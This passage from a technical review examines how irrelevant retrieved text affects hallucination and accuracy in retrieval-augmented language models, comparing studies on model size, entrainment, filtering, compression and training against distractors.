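Faithfulness scores, which measured agreement with GPT-4o's answers, didn't closely track model size. The 70B models' scores fell only from about 0.80 to 0.70 as noise increased. But the extractive models, with at most 560 million parameters, kept scoring higher than Llama 3 8B and GPT4All, probably because copying from the documents limits how much unsupported text they can produce.

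Each 70B model needed eight GPUs, while each smaller model needed one. Because the 70B models answered faster, they used only about 9 to 10 seconds of GPU time per question, compared with 5 to 6 for the 7B and 8B models. The main obstacle to using them is therefore getting eight GPUs. The researchers couldn't compare the costs of the GPT models because they had no access to price data.

Caldas and de Souza recommend models of around 7 billion parameters as a compromise. Better retrieval could make up for some of the lost accuracy. Nous Hermes 2 scored 80.3% with 40% noise, almost the same as Llama 3.1 70B with 80% noise. However, the prompts with less noise also contained more useful documents.

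In the test by Amiraz and colleagues, the losses from a strong distractor also shrank as model size increased across the three Llama models, with the right passage still in the prompt.

### Omissions and hallucinations in U-NIAH

In U-NIAH, Xiong and colleagues found that both omissions and hallucinations rose substantially with noise in Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. In Llama 3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, noise had less effect on omissions, but hallucinations still increased.

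Small models hallucinated more than large ones overall, and their increase above a noise share of 97% was larger. Large models also hallucinated more above that share than they did at lower ones.

Since omissions grew less in the large models, hallucinations probably accounted for a growing share of their errors, as in the made-up example. The paper doesn't state the error rates, so the size of that share is unknown. The pizza question may also have contributed, since a large model has presumably learned at least as many toppings as a small one.

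Small models were also more sensitive to how the chunks were arranged. Putting the best-ranked chunks last, next to the question, lowered the average score by 16.9% for Llama 3.1-8B and 10.8% for Qwen2.5-7B, but by only 3.9% for Llama 3.3-70B and 0.4% for Qwen2.5-72B. The small models were also nearly five times as likely as the large ones to express doubt about an answer they had found.

Retrieval helped small models most. The 7B and 8B models consistently did better with retrieval than with the whole document, whereas Qwen2.5-72B sometimes did better with the whole document.

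### When the evidence is missing

A large model's skill at finding facts helps little when the documents don't contain them. The next table gives Roig's results for three sizes of Llama 3.1, with fabrication rates at each model's best temperature and approximate grounding scores (accuracy on questions that a single document answers).

| Llama 3.1 | Grounding at 32,000 tokens | Fabrication at 32,000 tokens | Fabrication at 128,000 tokens |
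|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 67% | 39.98% | 32.15% |
| 70B | 90% | 49.50% | 56.67% |
| 405B | 95% | 26.51% | 30.62% |

Grounding improved with model size, but fabrication did not fall steadily. The 70B model was much better than the 8B model at finding facts, yet it invented answers more often. At 32,000 tokens, the 405B model fabricated about a third less often than the 8B model, although Roig describes their rates as comparable. At 128,000 tokens, the two rates were nearly equal.

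Joren and colleagues found that larger models (Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) did well when the context was sufficient, but often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it wasn't. Smaller models from the Gemma 2 and Mistral families often hallucinated or abstained even with sufficient context.

Gemma 2 27B generally hallucinated much more than the three larger models and had particular trouble when the context was insufficient. The main exception was HotpotQA, where the researchers attribute Gemma's higher accuracy to shorter retrieved text. Overall, the results don't support the conclusion that large models handle missing evidence worse than small ones. Among the larger models, Claude abstained more often than Gemini or GPT-4o on insufficient context but answered fewer questions correctly.

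Very small models may benefit little even from perfect retrieval. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) looked at questions that models could already answer without retrieved text. Adding perfect retrieval results made models of up to 3 billion parameters get about as many of these questions wrong as adding noisy results did. In a pilot test of 200 questions, Qwen2.5-3B scored 19.5% on exact match without retrieved text and 12.0% with it. Telling the model to use the text only when helpful raised the score to 12.5%. Some of the loss could come from wording, since exact-match scoring can reject a correct answer that is phrased differently.

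### How size affects contextual entrainment

*Llama See, Llama Do* measured contextual entrainment, the rise in a word's probability when the word appears in the prompt. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* extended the measurement to whole sentences and compared 20 models of different sizes from four families.

The study used factual prompts and opinion prompts. In the factual prompts, a sentence such as "Paris is part of France" came before a question about something else, such as which country Tokyo is in. The opinion prompts covered topics from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs. For example, a statement against having immigrants as neighbors came before a question about the importance of family.

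To measure entrainment, the researchers calculated how likely the model would be to write the context sentence as its reply, with and without that sentence in the prompt. If *c* is the context sentence and *q* is the question, then:

Entrainment = average log P(token of *c* | *c*, *q*, earlier tokens of *c*) − average log P(token of *c* | *q*, earlier tokens of *c*)

Suppose each token of the sentence had a 1% chance without the context and a 50% chance with it. The entrainment would be the natural log of 50, or about 3.9.

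The study's measure of distraction is the same calculation for a reply *r* that differs from the context sentence:

Distraction = average log P(token of *r* | *c*, *q*, earlier tokens of *r*) − average log P(token of *r* | *q*, earlier tokens of *r*)

A positive value of this measure means that the context made the reply more likely. Despite the measure's name, that is helpful if the reply is correct. Distraction in the ordinary sense shows up as a negative value for a correct reply.

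The next table gives Qwen3's results on the opinion prompts. The multipliers assume natural logarithms and show how much the context changed the typical probability of a token.

| Measure | Reply | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entrainment | The opinion in the prompt | 3.91 (about 50 times as likely) | 3.35 (about 29 times) |
| Distraction | An opinion that answers the question | 0.06 (1.06 times) | 0.27 (1.31 times) |

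The larger model was therefore less likely to repeat the context. The reply that became more likely was suitable, so the rise in distraction isn't evidence that the model made more errors.

The researchers also measured a reply that gave the opposite opinion on the context's subject. This reply neither appeared in the prompt nor answered the question, and its distraction score rose from roughly 0.4–0.6 in the smallest models of each family to 0.8–1.0 in the largest. They suggest that larger models pick up more of the context's topic and style, which makes related replies more likely even when the words are different. This could lead to off-topic answers, but the study didn't compare accuracy across model sizes.

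On the factual prompts, entrainment was also lower in larger models when the context was a true statement about something else. It was slightly higher in larger models when the context was a false statement about the subject of the question, such as "Tokyo is part of France".

In an earlier study, *Better and Worse with Scale*, Kukreja, Sah and colleagues (2026) found nearly the opposite for false statements. They measured how much a sentence placed before the question raised the logit of a single wrong word in Cerebras-GPT models of 111 million to 13 billion parameters, and found the same trends in the Pythia family.

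| Text placed before the question | Increase in the wrong word's logit, 111 million parameters | Increase, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| A false statement that answers the question | 9.69 | 2.30 |
| A true statement on a related subject | 7.06 | 3.90 |
| A random word | 0.82 | 1.97 |

The larger model was much less affected by false and related statements but more than twice as affected by random words. The related statements are the most like distractors in RAG. They raised the wrong word's logit by 5.71 more than the right answer's in the smallest model, but by only 0.55 more in the largest.

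The two studies may disagree about false statements because one measured a whole sentence and the other only the wrong word. The models in the earlier study are also much older. Neither study tested these explanations.

Kukreja and colleagues conclude that larger models are more susceptible to arbitrary noise, but their measurements don't show that this susceptibility causes more wrong answers. The right answer's logit without any context also rose with model size, so a random word's logit had to increase more to exceed it.

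Entrainment is also not the same as hallucination, since the prompt supports the repeated sentence even when it is false.

A small number of attention heads account for much of the effect. In models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, turning off 2 to 4% of the heads reduced average entrainment from 2.02 to 1.11, while turning off the same number of randomly chosen heads left it almost unchanged. Turning off the selected heads raised average accuracy from 60.7% to 64.5% on prompts with a context sentence, but lowered it by 2.3 points on prompts without one.

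### Stray instructions

Larger models can be worse at ignoring stray instructions in a document, such as a leftover note to output the text as JSON. In *The Curse of Helpfulness*, Su, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, DistractionIF, from documents that each contained three such notes. Models had to translate, edit or otherwise process the documents, and a response passed only if it completed the task, kept the right format and ignored all three notes.

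With reasoning switched off, the pass rate in the Qwen3 family fell from 66.0% at 0.6 billion parameters to 37.6% at 235 billion. Su and colleagues suggest that larger models read more structure and intent into a document and so mistake stray notes for real instructions, an error distinct from hallucination.

Turning on reasoning lowered the pass rate for smaller Qwen3 models of up to about 32 billion parameters, but raised it for three mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate the effects of design and size, because they had no equally large models that use all their parameters for each token.

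### What changes along with size

Mixture-of-experts models are also hard to classify by size. Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B has 80 billion parameters but uses about 3 billion for each token (its active parameters), so it could count as either large or small.

Roig's results include several pairs of models that match on one measure of size but have very different fabrication rates at 32,000 tokens.

| Models | What they share | Fabrication rates |
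|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B and its later 2507 version | Total parameters | 57.44% and 25.30% |
| DeepSeek V3 and V3.1 | Total and active parameters | 26.49% and 6.35% |
| Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B | Total parameters | 49.50% and 41.67% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B and Qwen3 Next 80B-A3B | Active parameters | 36.11% and 7.04% |

Size can't explain the differences in the first three pairs, so training is the most likely cause. The models in the last pair differ in total size, design and training.

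Roig found that a model's family predicts fabrication better than its size does. Family is still an imperfect predictor, because rates differ between versions of the same model. The later DeepSeek version fabricated only about a quarter as often as the earlier one, while GLM 4.7 fabricated far more often than GLM 4.5.

Within the original Qwen3 series, larger models did seem to fabricate less. The fabrication rate fell from 57.44% at 4B to 27.48% at 8B and 20.63% at 14B, then stayed about the same at 32B (21.03%). The 2507 version of the 4B model did slightly better than the original 8B model, so newer training gave about the same benefit as doubling the size.

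Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, can also make a large difference. The sentence-level study compared versions of the same models with and without it on factual questions the models had to answer from memory. The next table shows accuracy before and after the researchers added a true but unrelated statement.

| Model | Without instruction tuning | With instruction tuning |
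|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% to 44.7% | 79.2% to 73.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 57.0% to 7.6% | 80.8% to 74.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 67.4% to 54.4% | 80.8% to 81.4% |

The two versions of Llama were almost equally accurate without the added statement, but adding it lowered the untuned version's accuracy by 34.7 points and the tuned version's by only 6.2. The Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models had no instruction tuning, so their trends with size may not apply to the models that RAG systems normally use.

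Several comparisons between small and large models also mix generations. The 13-model study compared Llama 3 at 8B with Llama 3.1 at 70B, and U-NIAH compared Llama 3.1 at 8B with Llama 3.3 at 70B. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic haven't published the sizes of Gemini, GPT-4o and Claude, so "larger" is an inference from their performance. The two Qwen2.5 models in U-NIAH better isolate the effect of size because they belong to the same generation, but their training may also differ.

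## Filtering retrieved text before the model reads it

Software can remove noise before the language model reads the text by retrieving fewer chunks, dropping low-scoring ones, cutting irrelevant sentences or summarizing. Each of these can also remove evidence. In one comparison, the best filter shortened the prompt at least tenfold with little change in accuracy, while several older filters lowered accuracy. Most of the tests counted all errors together, so they don't show how often a filter replaced a hallucination with an omission.

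### What a filter removes and what it loses

Suppose a search returns 100 chunks and 3 contain needed facts, so the noise share is 97%. If a filter keeps 90% of the relevant chunks and drops 90% of the noise, on average 2.7 relevant chunks and 9.7 noise chunks remain, and the noise share falls to 9.7/12.4, or about 78%. At 600 tokens a chunk, the prompt shrinks from 60,000 tokens to about 7,400.

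If the filter's mistakes are independent, it keeps all three relevant chunks with a probability of 0.9³, or 73%, so it loses at least one of them 27% of the time. If the three chunks are so alike that the filter always keeps or drops them together, it loses them only 10% of the time.

The next table applies the same filter to questions that need different numbers of chunks.

| Relevant chunks out of 100 | Noise share before | Noise share after | Chance of losing at least one |
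|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 92% | 10% |
| 3 | 97% | 78% | 27% |
| 7 | 93% | 60% | 52% |
| 15 | 85% | 39% | 79% |

Filtering lowers the noise share most for the questions that are most likely to lose evidence. A looser filter that keeps 98% of the relevant chunks and drops 70% of the noise would lose evidence on only 6% of the three-chunk questions but leave a noise share of 91%.

In the Marlow Street example, a filter that dropped the notice about insurance would cause an omission. A grader that saw only the filtered prompt couldn't detect the omission, because the remaining text would fully support the answer. If the filter dropped both registration chunks, the model would have to abstain to avoid a hallucination.

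Whether a filter reduces hallucination overall depends on how the model handles incomplete evidence. Suppose a model hallucinates on 10% of questions when it gets all 100 chunks, and on 3% when the filtered prompt still has all three relevant ones. If it hallucinates on a share *x* of the questions that lost a chunk, the overall rate is:

0.729 × 3% + 0.271 × *x*

The hallucination rate with the filter is below 10% only if *x* is below about 29%. On the difficult cases that Joren and colleagues tested, the rate with insufficient context was 15.4% for GPT-4o and 40.4% for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The filter would cut hallucinations from 10% to about 6% at GPT-4o's rate, but raise them to about 13% at Gemini's.

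If a question needs all three chunks, the filtered prompt can support a complete answer at most 73% of the time. Filtering can therefore produce more complete answers only if the model gave them less than 73% of the time with the noise left in, so it mainly helps models that handle noise badly.

### Retrieving fewer chunks

Reducing k, the number of passages retrieved, shortens the prompt without extra processing, but it relies entirely on the search step's ranking. Cao, Radhakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Retrieval Robustness of Large Language Models*, gave 11 models between 5 and 100 Wikipedia passages for each of 1,500 questions. For most models, average accuracy generally rose with the number of passages, presumably because a wider search found more of the answers.

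Individual answers were less stable, because each increase corrected some and made others wrong. On about 14% of the questions, Mistral Large answered correctly without retrieved text but incorrectly with it, and its overall accuracy was lower with retrieval than without. Always keeping the better of the two answers would have raised its accuracy by about 12 points.

The researchers also had the models pick out the relevant passages before answering, but this didn't make the answers more stable. They suspect that real search results contain harder distractors than artificial tests do. Having the models draft an answer from memory first did help, although it seemed to limit their peak accuracy. Drafting from memory could also encourage answers that the documents don't support, which the researchers couldn't detect because they graded only correctness.

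In *ReFilter*, by contrast, Chen, Ke and colleagues (2026) found that accuracy rose to a peak and then fell as k increased, even though the search kept finding more of the evidence. The best k therefore varies with the model and the documents.

An adaptive top-k sets k separately for each question, for example by stopping where the similarity scores drop sharply. Xiong and colleagues adjusted k by hand, retrieving more chunks for questions with more planted facts, but in a real system the number of facts an answer needs isn't known in advance.

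### Score cut-offs and reranking

A score cut-off drops every chunk that scores below a set value, so it can return many chunks for one question and none for another. The right value is hard to choose because scores aren't always comparable between questions. In *Provence*, Chirkova, Formal and colleagues (2025) tried a cut-off on the similarity scores of an older sentence filter. It often did worse than keeping a fixed number of sentences because the range of scores differed between questions.

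A reranker reads the question and the passage together, which usually scores relevance more accurately than comparing separate embeddings. But it normally scores each passage on its own, which can be a problem when an answer depends on several passages. If someone asks where the director of a film was born, the passage with the birthplace may not mention the film.

This may explain a result that Tungsununtham, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues (2026) report in *EffComp*. They retrieved 30 passages per question and kept the ten that a reranker scored highest. Gemma 2 9B's accuracy rose from 77.4% to 79.9% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, but fell from 29.1% to 23.8% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions require combining facts. Reranking can also leave the most distracting irrelevant text in the prompt, because that text resembles an answer.

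### Removing irrelevant sentences

Dropping whole chunks leaves irrelevant text inside the relevant ones. Provence, the sentence filter that Chirkova and colleagues developed, reads a question with a passage and estimates the probability that each token belongs in the prompt. It keeps a sentence if more than half of its tokens pass a threshold, so it can keep the whole passage or none of it. To create the training labels, the researchers had Llama 3 8B answer questions from passages and cite the sentences it used.

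Provence removed 50% to 80% of the text, depending on the question set, with little or no loss of accuracy for Llama 2 7B. Accuracy improved on PopQA, a set of single-fact questions. But the system retrieved only five passages per question and had already reranked them, so these prompts were far less noisy than the 100-chunk example.

In a smaller test, the researchers inserted answers at random positions in 100 passages. Provence usually kept the right sentence, but it did worse when that sentence was at the very start or end of the passage, because few of its training examples had relevant sentences there. Splitting documents into chunks can easily leave a fact at the start or end of a passage.

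A combined version of Provence reranks and prunes passages in one pass, so pruning adds almost no computing time if the system already uses a reranker. This version ranked passages about as well as the original reranker. Removing about half of the text also let the language model generate answers 1.2 to 2 times as fast.

### Compressing the retrieved text

*RECOMP* (Xu, Shi and Choi, 2023) introduced two early compressors for retrieved text. The extractive one compares embeddings and copies the sentences that best match the question. The abstractive one writes a summary, or returns nothing if the text doesn't seem useful. On question answering, the best compressor cut the text to 5–10% of its length and lowered accuracy by less than 10% in relative terms.

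Returning nothing can improve accuracy if the model already knows the answer. But unless the prompt tells the model to abstain, it will probably answer from memory, without support from any retrieved text. The summaries can also contain invented statements. Xu and colleagues didn't specifically train the summarizer to be faithful, and they warn that abstractive methods can easily hallucinate.

*LongLLMLingua* (2023) uses a language model to select passages and then delete individual tokens, taking the question into account. A system that uses it must therefore compress the same document again for every new question.

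Chirkova and colleagues timed these methods on an older GPU as they processed five passages for each of 50 questions. Extractive RECOMP took 12 seconds, the standalone version of Provence took 25, LongLLMLingua took 194 and abstractive RECOMP took 499. Abstractive RECOMP is slow because it generates its summary one token at a time.

### Different filters on the same questions

EffComp, the newer compressor that Tungsununtham and colleagues propose, uses a small model to read all the sentences together and choose which to keep. This lets it drop repeated information and keep sentences that are useful only in combination. The table shows Gemma 2 9B's accuracy, which reflects all types of error.

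| Text given to the model | Times shorter | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Natural Questions | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 passages | 1 | 34.6% | 29.1% | 30.1% | 77.4% |
| Best 10 after reranking | 3 | 35.2% | 23.8% | 29.6% | 79.9% |
| LongLLMLingua | 5 | 31.8% | 21.8% | 25.7% | 78.4% |
| RECOMP, extractive | 29–32 | 25.6% | 17.4% | 22.8% | 73.1% |
| RECOMP, abstractive | 48–139 | 27.9% | 21.0% | 27.6% | 73.0% |
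| EffComp with reranking | 14–50 | 36.3% | 25.0% | 29.0% | 79.5% |
| EffComp without reranking | 10–33 | 37.4% | 28.9% | 31.1% | 78.9% |

EffComp without reranking matched or beat the full text on all four question sets. The researchers trained it on HotpotQA using Gemma's own answers as feedback, which probably helped most on HotpotQA. They left out training questions that Gemma could answer without any text, because the compressor would otherwise have learned to delete everything.

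On HotpotQA, EffComp kept 91% of the supporting sentences, close to the 90% in the worked example. If a question needs two such sentences and the chance of losing one doesn't depend on whether the other is lost, EffComp loses at least one of them 17% of the time.

The effect of compression also depended on the model. On 500 HotpotQA questions, every compressor raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy, from 28.0% with the full text to between 31.4% and 45.0%, but most lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from its full-text score of 35.8%. Claude's starting score is suspiciously low. If Claude often declined to answer when given all 30 passages, the scoring would have marked those replies wrong, and the gain could reflect fewer refusals rather than fewer hallucinations.

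Compressing retrieved text can raise average accuracy while making many correct answers wrong. Panthi and Abdelfattah (2026), in *Compression Is Not Evaluation-Neutral*, gave 20 models the same compressed text for each of 500 HotpotQA questions. An extractive RECOMP compressor raised average accuracy by 7.4 points. It corrected 19.1% of all answers but made wrong 35.7% of those that were right without compression, which works out to about 12% of all answers.

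The model with the lowest score on uncompressed text gained 23.8 points, and the model with the highest score lost 0.2. This fits the expectation that filters mainly help models that do poorly on the full prompt. Four compressors, including Provence and RECOMP, lowered average accuracy by 1.9 to 2.7 points on NQ-Open, a set of single-fact questions.

RECOMP's gain on HotpotQA also conflicts with its loss in the table above. Panthi and Abdelfattah started from the ten paragraphs that HotpotQA supplies with each question, while Tungsununtham and colleagues retrieved 30 passages from Wikipedia. The two studies also scored answers differently.

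### Filtering inside the model

ReFilter, Chen and colleagues' method, keeps the retrieved text out of the prompt. A separate encoder turns each retrieved token into a list of numbers, and a gate weights the token based on its content and the question. ReFilter then adds the weighted sum of these lists to the language model's internal state in one of its last layers.

ReFilter's weights don't have to add up to 100%, so noise doesn't automatically take weight away from evidence as it does in ordinary attention. But ReFilter rescales the weighted sum to a standard size before adding it, so any noise that gets through the gate can still dilute the evidence.

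To test robustness, the researchers replaced 33% and then 66% of the retrieved content with random text from medical Wikipedia articles. ReFilter's scores fell less than those of the other methods, though the paper plots the declines without giving the numbers. The scores measure overlap with the expected answer, not hallucination. Because the medical text was unrelated to the general-knowledge questions, the test doesn't show how well ReFilter handles distractors that are on topic. Part of each decline may also come from losing evidence that the random text replaced.

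With normal search results and training on each question set, ReFilter raised Qwen2.5 14B's average score from 34.3 with ordinary RAG to 37.1. When ReFilter was trained on general data instead, the average was 34.2, no better than ordinary RAG, but two of the four models tested gained about three points with general training.

Finer filtering does not always improve results. Filtering by token instead of by chunk raised a smaller Qwen model's average score from 24.1 to 25.2 but lowered its HotpotQA score from 23.0 to 20.4.

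ReFilter must be trained for each language model and needs access to that model's internal state, which rules out most proprietary models. It took 280 milliseconds for a single question, compared with 212 for ordinary RAG, but was faster when the system processed many questions at once.

### Searching again when the first results look weak

A filter can't recover evidence that the search missed. Corrective retrieval (CRAG), a method from 2024, uses a small model to grade the retrieved passages before the language model answers. If none of them is good enough, the system searches the web instead.

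A system can also wait to intervene until the answer shows signs of uncertainty. Olufadewa, Adesina and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Context Window*, measured entropy over the first 30 tokens of each answer. If the entropy exceeded a threshold, the system discarded the answer and gave the full documents to a model with a long context window. Like a new search, this recovers evidence that the first search missed.

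In a test of 2,000 answers about financial filings, 94% of the answers with entropy below 0.6 were factually grounded, while 72% of those with entropy above 1.8 contained hallucinations. The researchers had included distractors designed to produce high entropy, so entropy may predict hallucinations less well on ordinary questions. It also misses confident mistakes, such as the roughly 6% of low-entropy answers that were not grounded.

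On LongBench v2, a test with very long documents, the system scored 56.9%, compared with 41.2% for ordinary RAG and 58.4% for always reading the full documents. Across the tests, it cost an average of about $0.024 per question, compared with $0.082 for always reading the full documents. The average wait was 9.8 seconds, compared with 1.2 seconds for ordinary RAG and 48.5 seconds for always reading the full documents.

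Part of the gain may come from switching models, because Llama 4 Maverick wrote the first answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the second. The size of the gain is also hard to explain. The system reportedly sent only 18.2% of questions to Gemini, so a gain of 15.7 points would require at least 86% of those answers to change from wrong to right. Gemini was right only 58.4% of the time when it read everything. The figures would fit better if the 18.2% excluded questions that went straight to Gemini, or if Gemini received a larger share of questions on this test.

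*EnComp* (2026) notes that repeated searching often takes longer, uses more tokens and brings in irrelevant details. Further searches also made models less likely to abstain correctly in the *Minecraft* test, so a system needs a limit on retries and an instruction to abstain when the retries fail.

### The order of the remaining chunks

Reordering the chunks takes almost no computation and doesn't remove any evidence. In U-NIAH, putting the most relevant chunk last instead of first mainly lowered the scores of small models, by as much as 16.89% for Llama 3.1 8B. These scores combine all types of error. In contexts of up to 16,000 tokens, Xiong and colleagues also found that this order raised the omission rate by about 59% in relative terms. They suggest that small models focus on the start of the prompt, where irrelevant text then interferes.

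With 64,000 to 128,000 tokens, putting the best chunk last lowered the score on the pizza question from 8.75 to 8.06 but slightly raised the score on the rainbow question, from 7.49 to 7.59.

Cao and colleagues found that passage order made only a small difference on their Wikipedia questions. GPT-4o and o3-mini did best with the top-ranked passage first, while the other models they compared did slightly better with it last. The best order often varied from question to question. Putting the top-ranked passage first is a reasonable default for a small model with a long prompt, but a team should test both orders on its own questions.

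### Measuring noise and unsupported answers on one's own data

To test a filter, a team can start with a few hundred real questions and save both the original chunks and the exact text that reached the model. For each question, a person lists the facts that a complete answer needs and marks the chunks that contain them, before and after filtering. The share of unmarked chunks in a prompt is its noise share, and comparing the two sets of marks shows how often the filter lost a needed fact. If the filter removes sentences or writes summaries, the team should also measure the noise share in tokens, because a chunk count doesn't show what was removed within each chunk.

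The next step is to split each answer into separate claims and check them against the original chunks rather than a summary, because the model may repeat something the summarizer invented. Reviewers should record unsupported claims, missing facts and abstentions separately, along with whether the answer was correct. If a language model does the grading, people should check a sample of its decisions, because a weak grader can miss most unsupported additions, as one did in Mohammadi's pilot study.

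The test also needs questions whose answers aren't in the prompt. The team can create these by removing every marked chunk from some prompts and leaving the irrelevant text. Reviewers should confirm that the remaining text doesn't contain the answer, then count how often the model answers anyway.

To judge a filter, the team should run the same questions with and without it and count how many answers gain hallucinations and how many lose them. Suppose the filter removes hallucinations from 20 answers and introduces them in 8 others. If it had no real effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. Small samples also leave a lot of uncertainty about the hallucination rate. If 20 of 200 answers contain hallucinations, the true rate could plausibly be from 7% to 15%.

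To isolate the effect of noise, the team should keep all the evidence in the prompt and add irrelevant chunks in stages, instead of comparing questions that need different numbers of facts. It can then repeat the test with neutral filler of the same length.

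## Training models to ignore noise or to decline

Training changes how a model responds to noise and leaves the prompt intact, whereas filters sometimes remove evidence along with the noise. In one study, training on strong distractors raised accuracy, mostly because the models answered more questions correctly when no passage was relevant. Training a model to say "I don't know" backfired, but a separate program that decided when to withhold an answer made the remaining answers more accurate. The figures below measure accuracy unless the text says they count hallucinations or abstentions.

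### Early methods

Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 13B on about 1,000 Google search questions in *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context* (2023). Each question came with one passage, which was equally likely to be the top search result, a low-ranked result or a passage for another question. The training target was always the correct answer, so the model had to learn to answer from memory when the passage was useless.

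Averaged over three question sets, this model scored 3.2 points higher than one trained only on top results when given a random passage, but only 0.2 points higher when given the top result. With top results, it scored 45.7% on the Google questions, compared with 42.4% for the best untrained version of Llama 2 70B.

*Chain-of-Note* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) trained Llama 2 7B to write a note on each passage before answering. In each note, the model judges whether the passage answers the question, gives useful background or is irrelevant. If every passage is irrelevant and the model doesn't know the answer, it should reply "unknown". GPT-4 wrote the 10,000 training examples.

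Average exact-match accuracy rose from 64.9% to 67.7% with no noise, and from 39.7% to 47.7% at a noise share of 100%. On questions about recent news, the refusal rate rose from 6.1% to 15.0%. The paper's text reports this gain as 10.5 points, but the two rates differ by 8.9. About 71% of the news questions still got an answer that didn't match the expected one, down from 78%. Writing the notes also raised the time per question from 0.6 to 12 seconds. A version trained both with and without notes, which then answered without them, took 0.6 seconds and was only slightly less robust.

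### Training on strong distractors

Amiraz and colleagues used their distraction scores to build a harder training set from 800 Google questions, each with five passages. Half of the prompts contained one relevant passage and the four most distracting passages available, while the rest contained only distractors. For comparison, they trained the same models on the top five search results, with and without a reranker.

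They tested the models on other Google questions and on three question sets they hadn't used in training. The next table shows the published accuracy averaged over all four sets.

| Training passages | Llama 3.2 3B, relevant passage present | Llama 3.2 3B, none present | Llama 3.1 8B, relevant passage present | Llama 3.1 8B, none present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 60.2% | 20.8% | 64.6% | 20.1% |
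| Search results | 63.6% | 19.9% | 70.7% | 30.7% |
| Reranked results | 61.9% | 18.7% | 71.4% | 31.7% |
| Strong distractors | 65.1% | 31.4% | 69.4% | 39.8% |

The paper's best-known figure, a gain of up to 7.5%, corresponds to the 3B model's result on WebQA, one of the unseen datasets. The model scored 49.7% after training on strong distractors, 42.1% after training on ordinary search results, and 41.9% without training.

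Most of the benefit came when no relevant passage was present. Amiraz and colleagues suggest that the models became better at using their memory despite misleading text. Answers from memory still count as hallucinations under a strict test that requires the retrieved text to support them. The training also included no examples of declining, since the target was the correct answer even when all five passages were distractors.

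The comparison may slightly favor the harder training set because a third of the test prompts used passages collected the same way as that set's passages. However, the large gains on prompts without a relevant passage also appeared when the passages were ordinary search results. The training sets may also have differed in how many prompts lacked a relevant passage, which could account for part of the gain.

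Other studies differ on whether difficult distractors are worth the effort. In *LongTraceRL* (2026), training with random documents produced the lowest score of the strategies compared, probably because those documents were too easy to ignore. *Revisiting Robust RAG* (2025) found that the benefit of complex training methods dropped sharply as models became more capable, and that strong models generalized well even after training on randomly selected documents. Amiraz and colleagues' results are consistent with a shrinking benefit. Averaged over the four test sets, training with strong distractors beat the best alternative by 4.9 points for the 3B model but only about 1.7 for the 8B model.

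### Five approaches tested on NoisyBench

*Lost in the Noise* compared several ways to make reasoning models more robust:

- **Prompting** told the model to find the relevant material in the context before answering.
- **Context engineering** used Gemini 3 to revise the prompt repeatedly or to build up a collection of advice from earlier problems.
- **Supervised training** taught the model to reproduce a reference passage and the correct answer.
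- **Reinforcement learning on outcomes** rewarded the model for correct final answers.
- **Rationale-aware reward (RARE)** added a reward for identifying the helpful source.

The training data came from NoisyInstruct, a collection the researchers built from questions, answers, helpful hints and distractors. Some examples had only the question, and others added a hint, a distractor or both. The target was always an answer, so the collection doesn't specifically teach models to decline when evidence is missing.

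In this form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and training makes those that earn above-average rewards more likely. In RARE, the model copies or paraphrases useful information into a marked section of its reasoning. A second model compares that section with the correct source and gives a reward if they match.

Suppose a model writes two correct answers, one after quoting the right passage and the other after quoting a distractor. A reward based only on whether the answer is correct gives each one 1, so training favors neither. If RARE adds 1 for quoting the right passage, the first answer gets 2 and the second gets 1, so training favors the first.

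The next table shows results with distractors in the prompt. The scores for all 11 tasks are the paper's harmonic means, and the scores for the three document tasks are ordinary means of the published results.

| Method | Qwen3 4B, all tasks | Qwen3 4B, documents | Llama 8B, all tasks | Llama 8B, documents | Qwen3 30B, all tasks | Qwen3 30B, documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 24.6 | 26.5 | 6.3 | 18.4 | 41.6 | 48.3 |
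| Prompting | 25.0 | 27.7 | 14.4 | 17.1 | 42.2 | 52.8 |
| Supervised training | 16.7 | 18.4 | 14.7 | 16.5 | 27.5 | 30.4 |
| Outcome reward | 31.5 | 27.4 | 23.4 | 36.1 | 42.3 | 51.4 |
| Outcome reward and RARE | 33.4 | 29.7 | 25.6 | 32.7 | 44.4 | 53.2 |

RARE had the highest average across all tasks for each model, but its advantage on document tasks was less consistent. For the Llama model, adding RARE lowered the score on all three document tasks compared with rewarding outcomes alone. Although the paper concludes that prompting fails, prompting did almost as well as RARE on document tasks for Qwen3 30B.

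The effects also varied by task. With distractors, Qwen3 4B scored 20.8 on graduate science questions without training, 29.5 with outcome rewards and 36.8 with RARE. RARE gave no benefit beyond outcome rewards on competition mathematics, where the three scores were 14.4, 27.2 and 25.5, or on MuSiQue, where they were 17.5, 22.4 and 20.5.

Supervised training usually lowered scores, even with milder noise. With random documents, it reduced Qwen3 4B's MuSiQue score from 60.4 to 28.7. The researchers attribute such losses to catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages abilities the model already had. Context engineering helped little because it removed only part of the noise and sometimes discarded necessary information. The noise could also mislead the model doing the editing.

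The paper's largest reported gain for Qwen3 4B appears to be a misprint. With random documents, the paper reports a harmonic mean of 55.5 for RARE, up 55.4% from 35.7. The harmonic mean of the 11 listed scores is about 44.7, a gain of 25%. The reported 55.5 is also higher than the scores' ordinary mean of 51.0, which a harmonic mean can't exceed.

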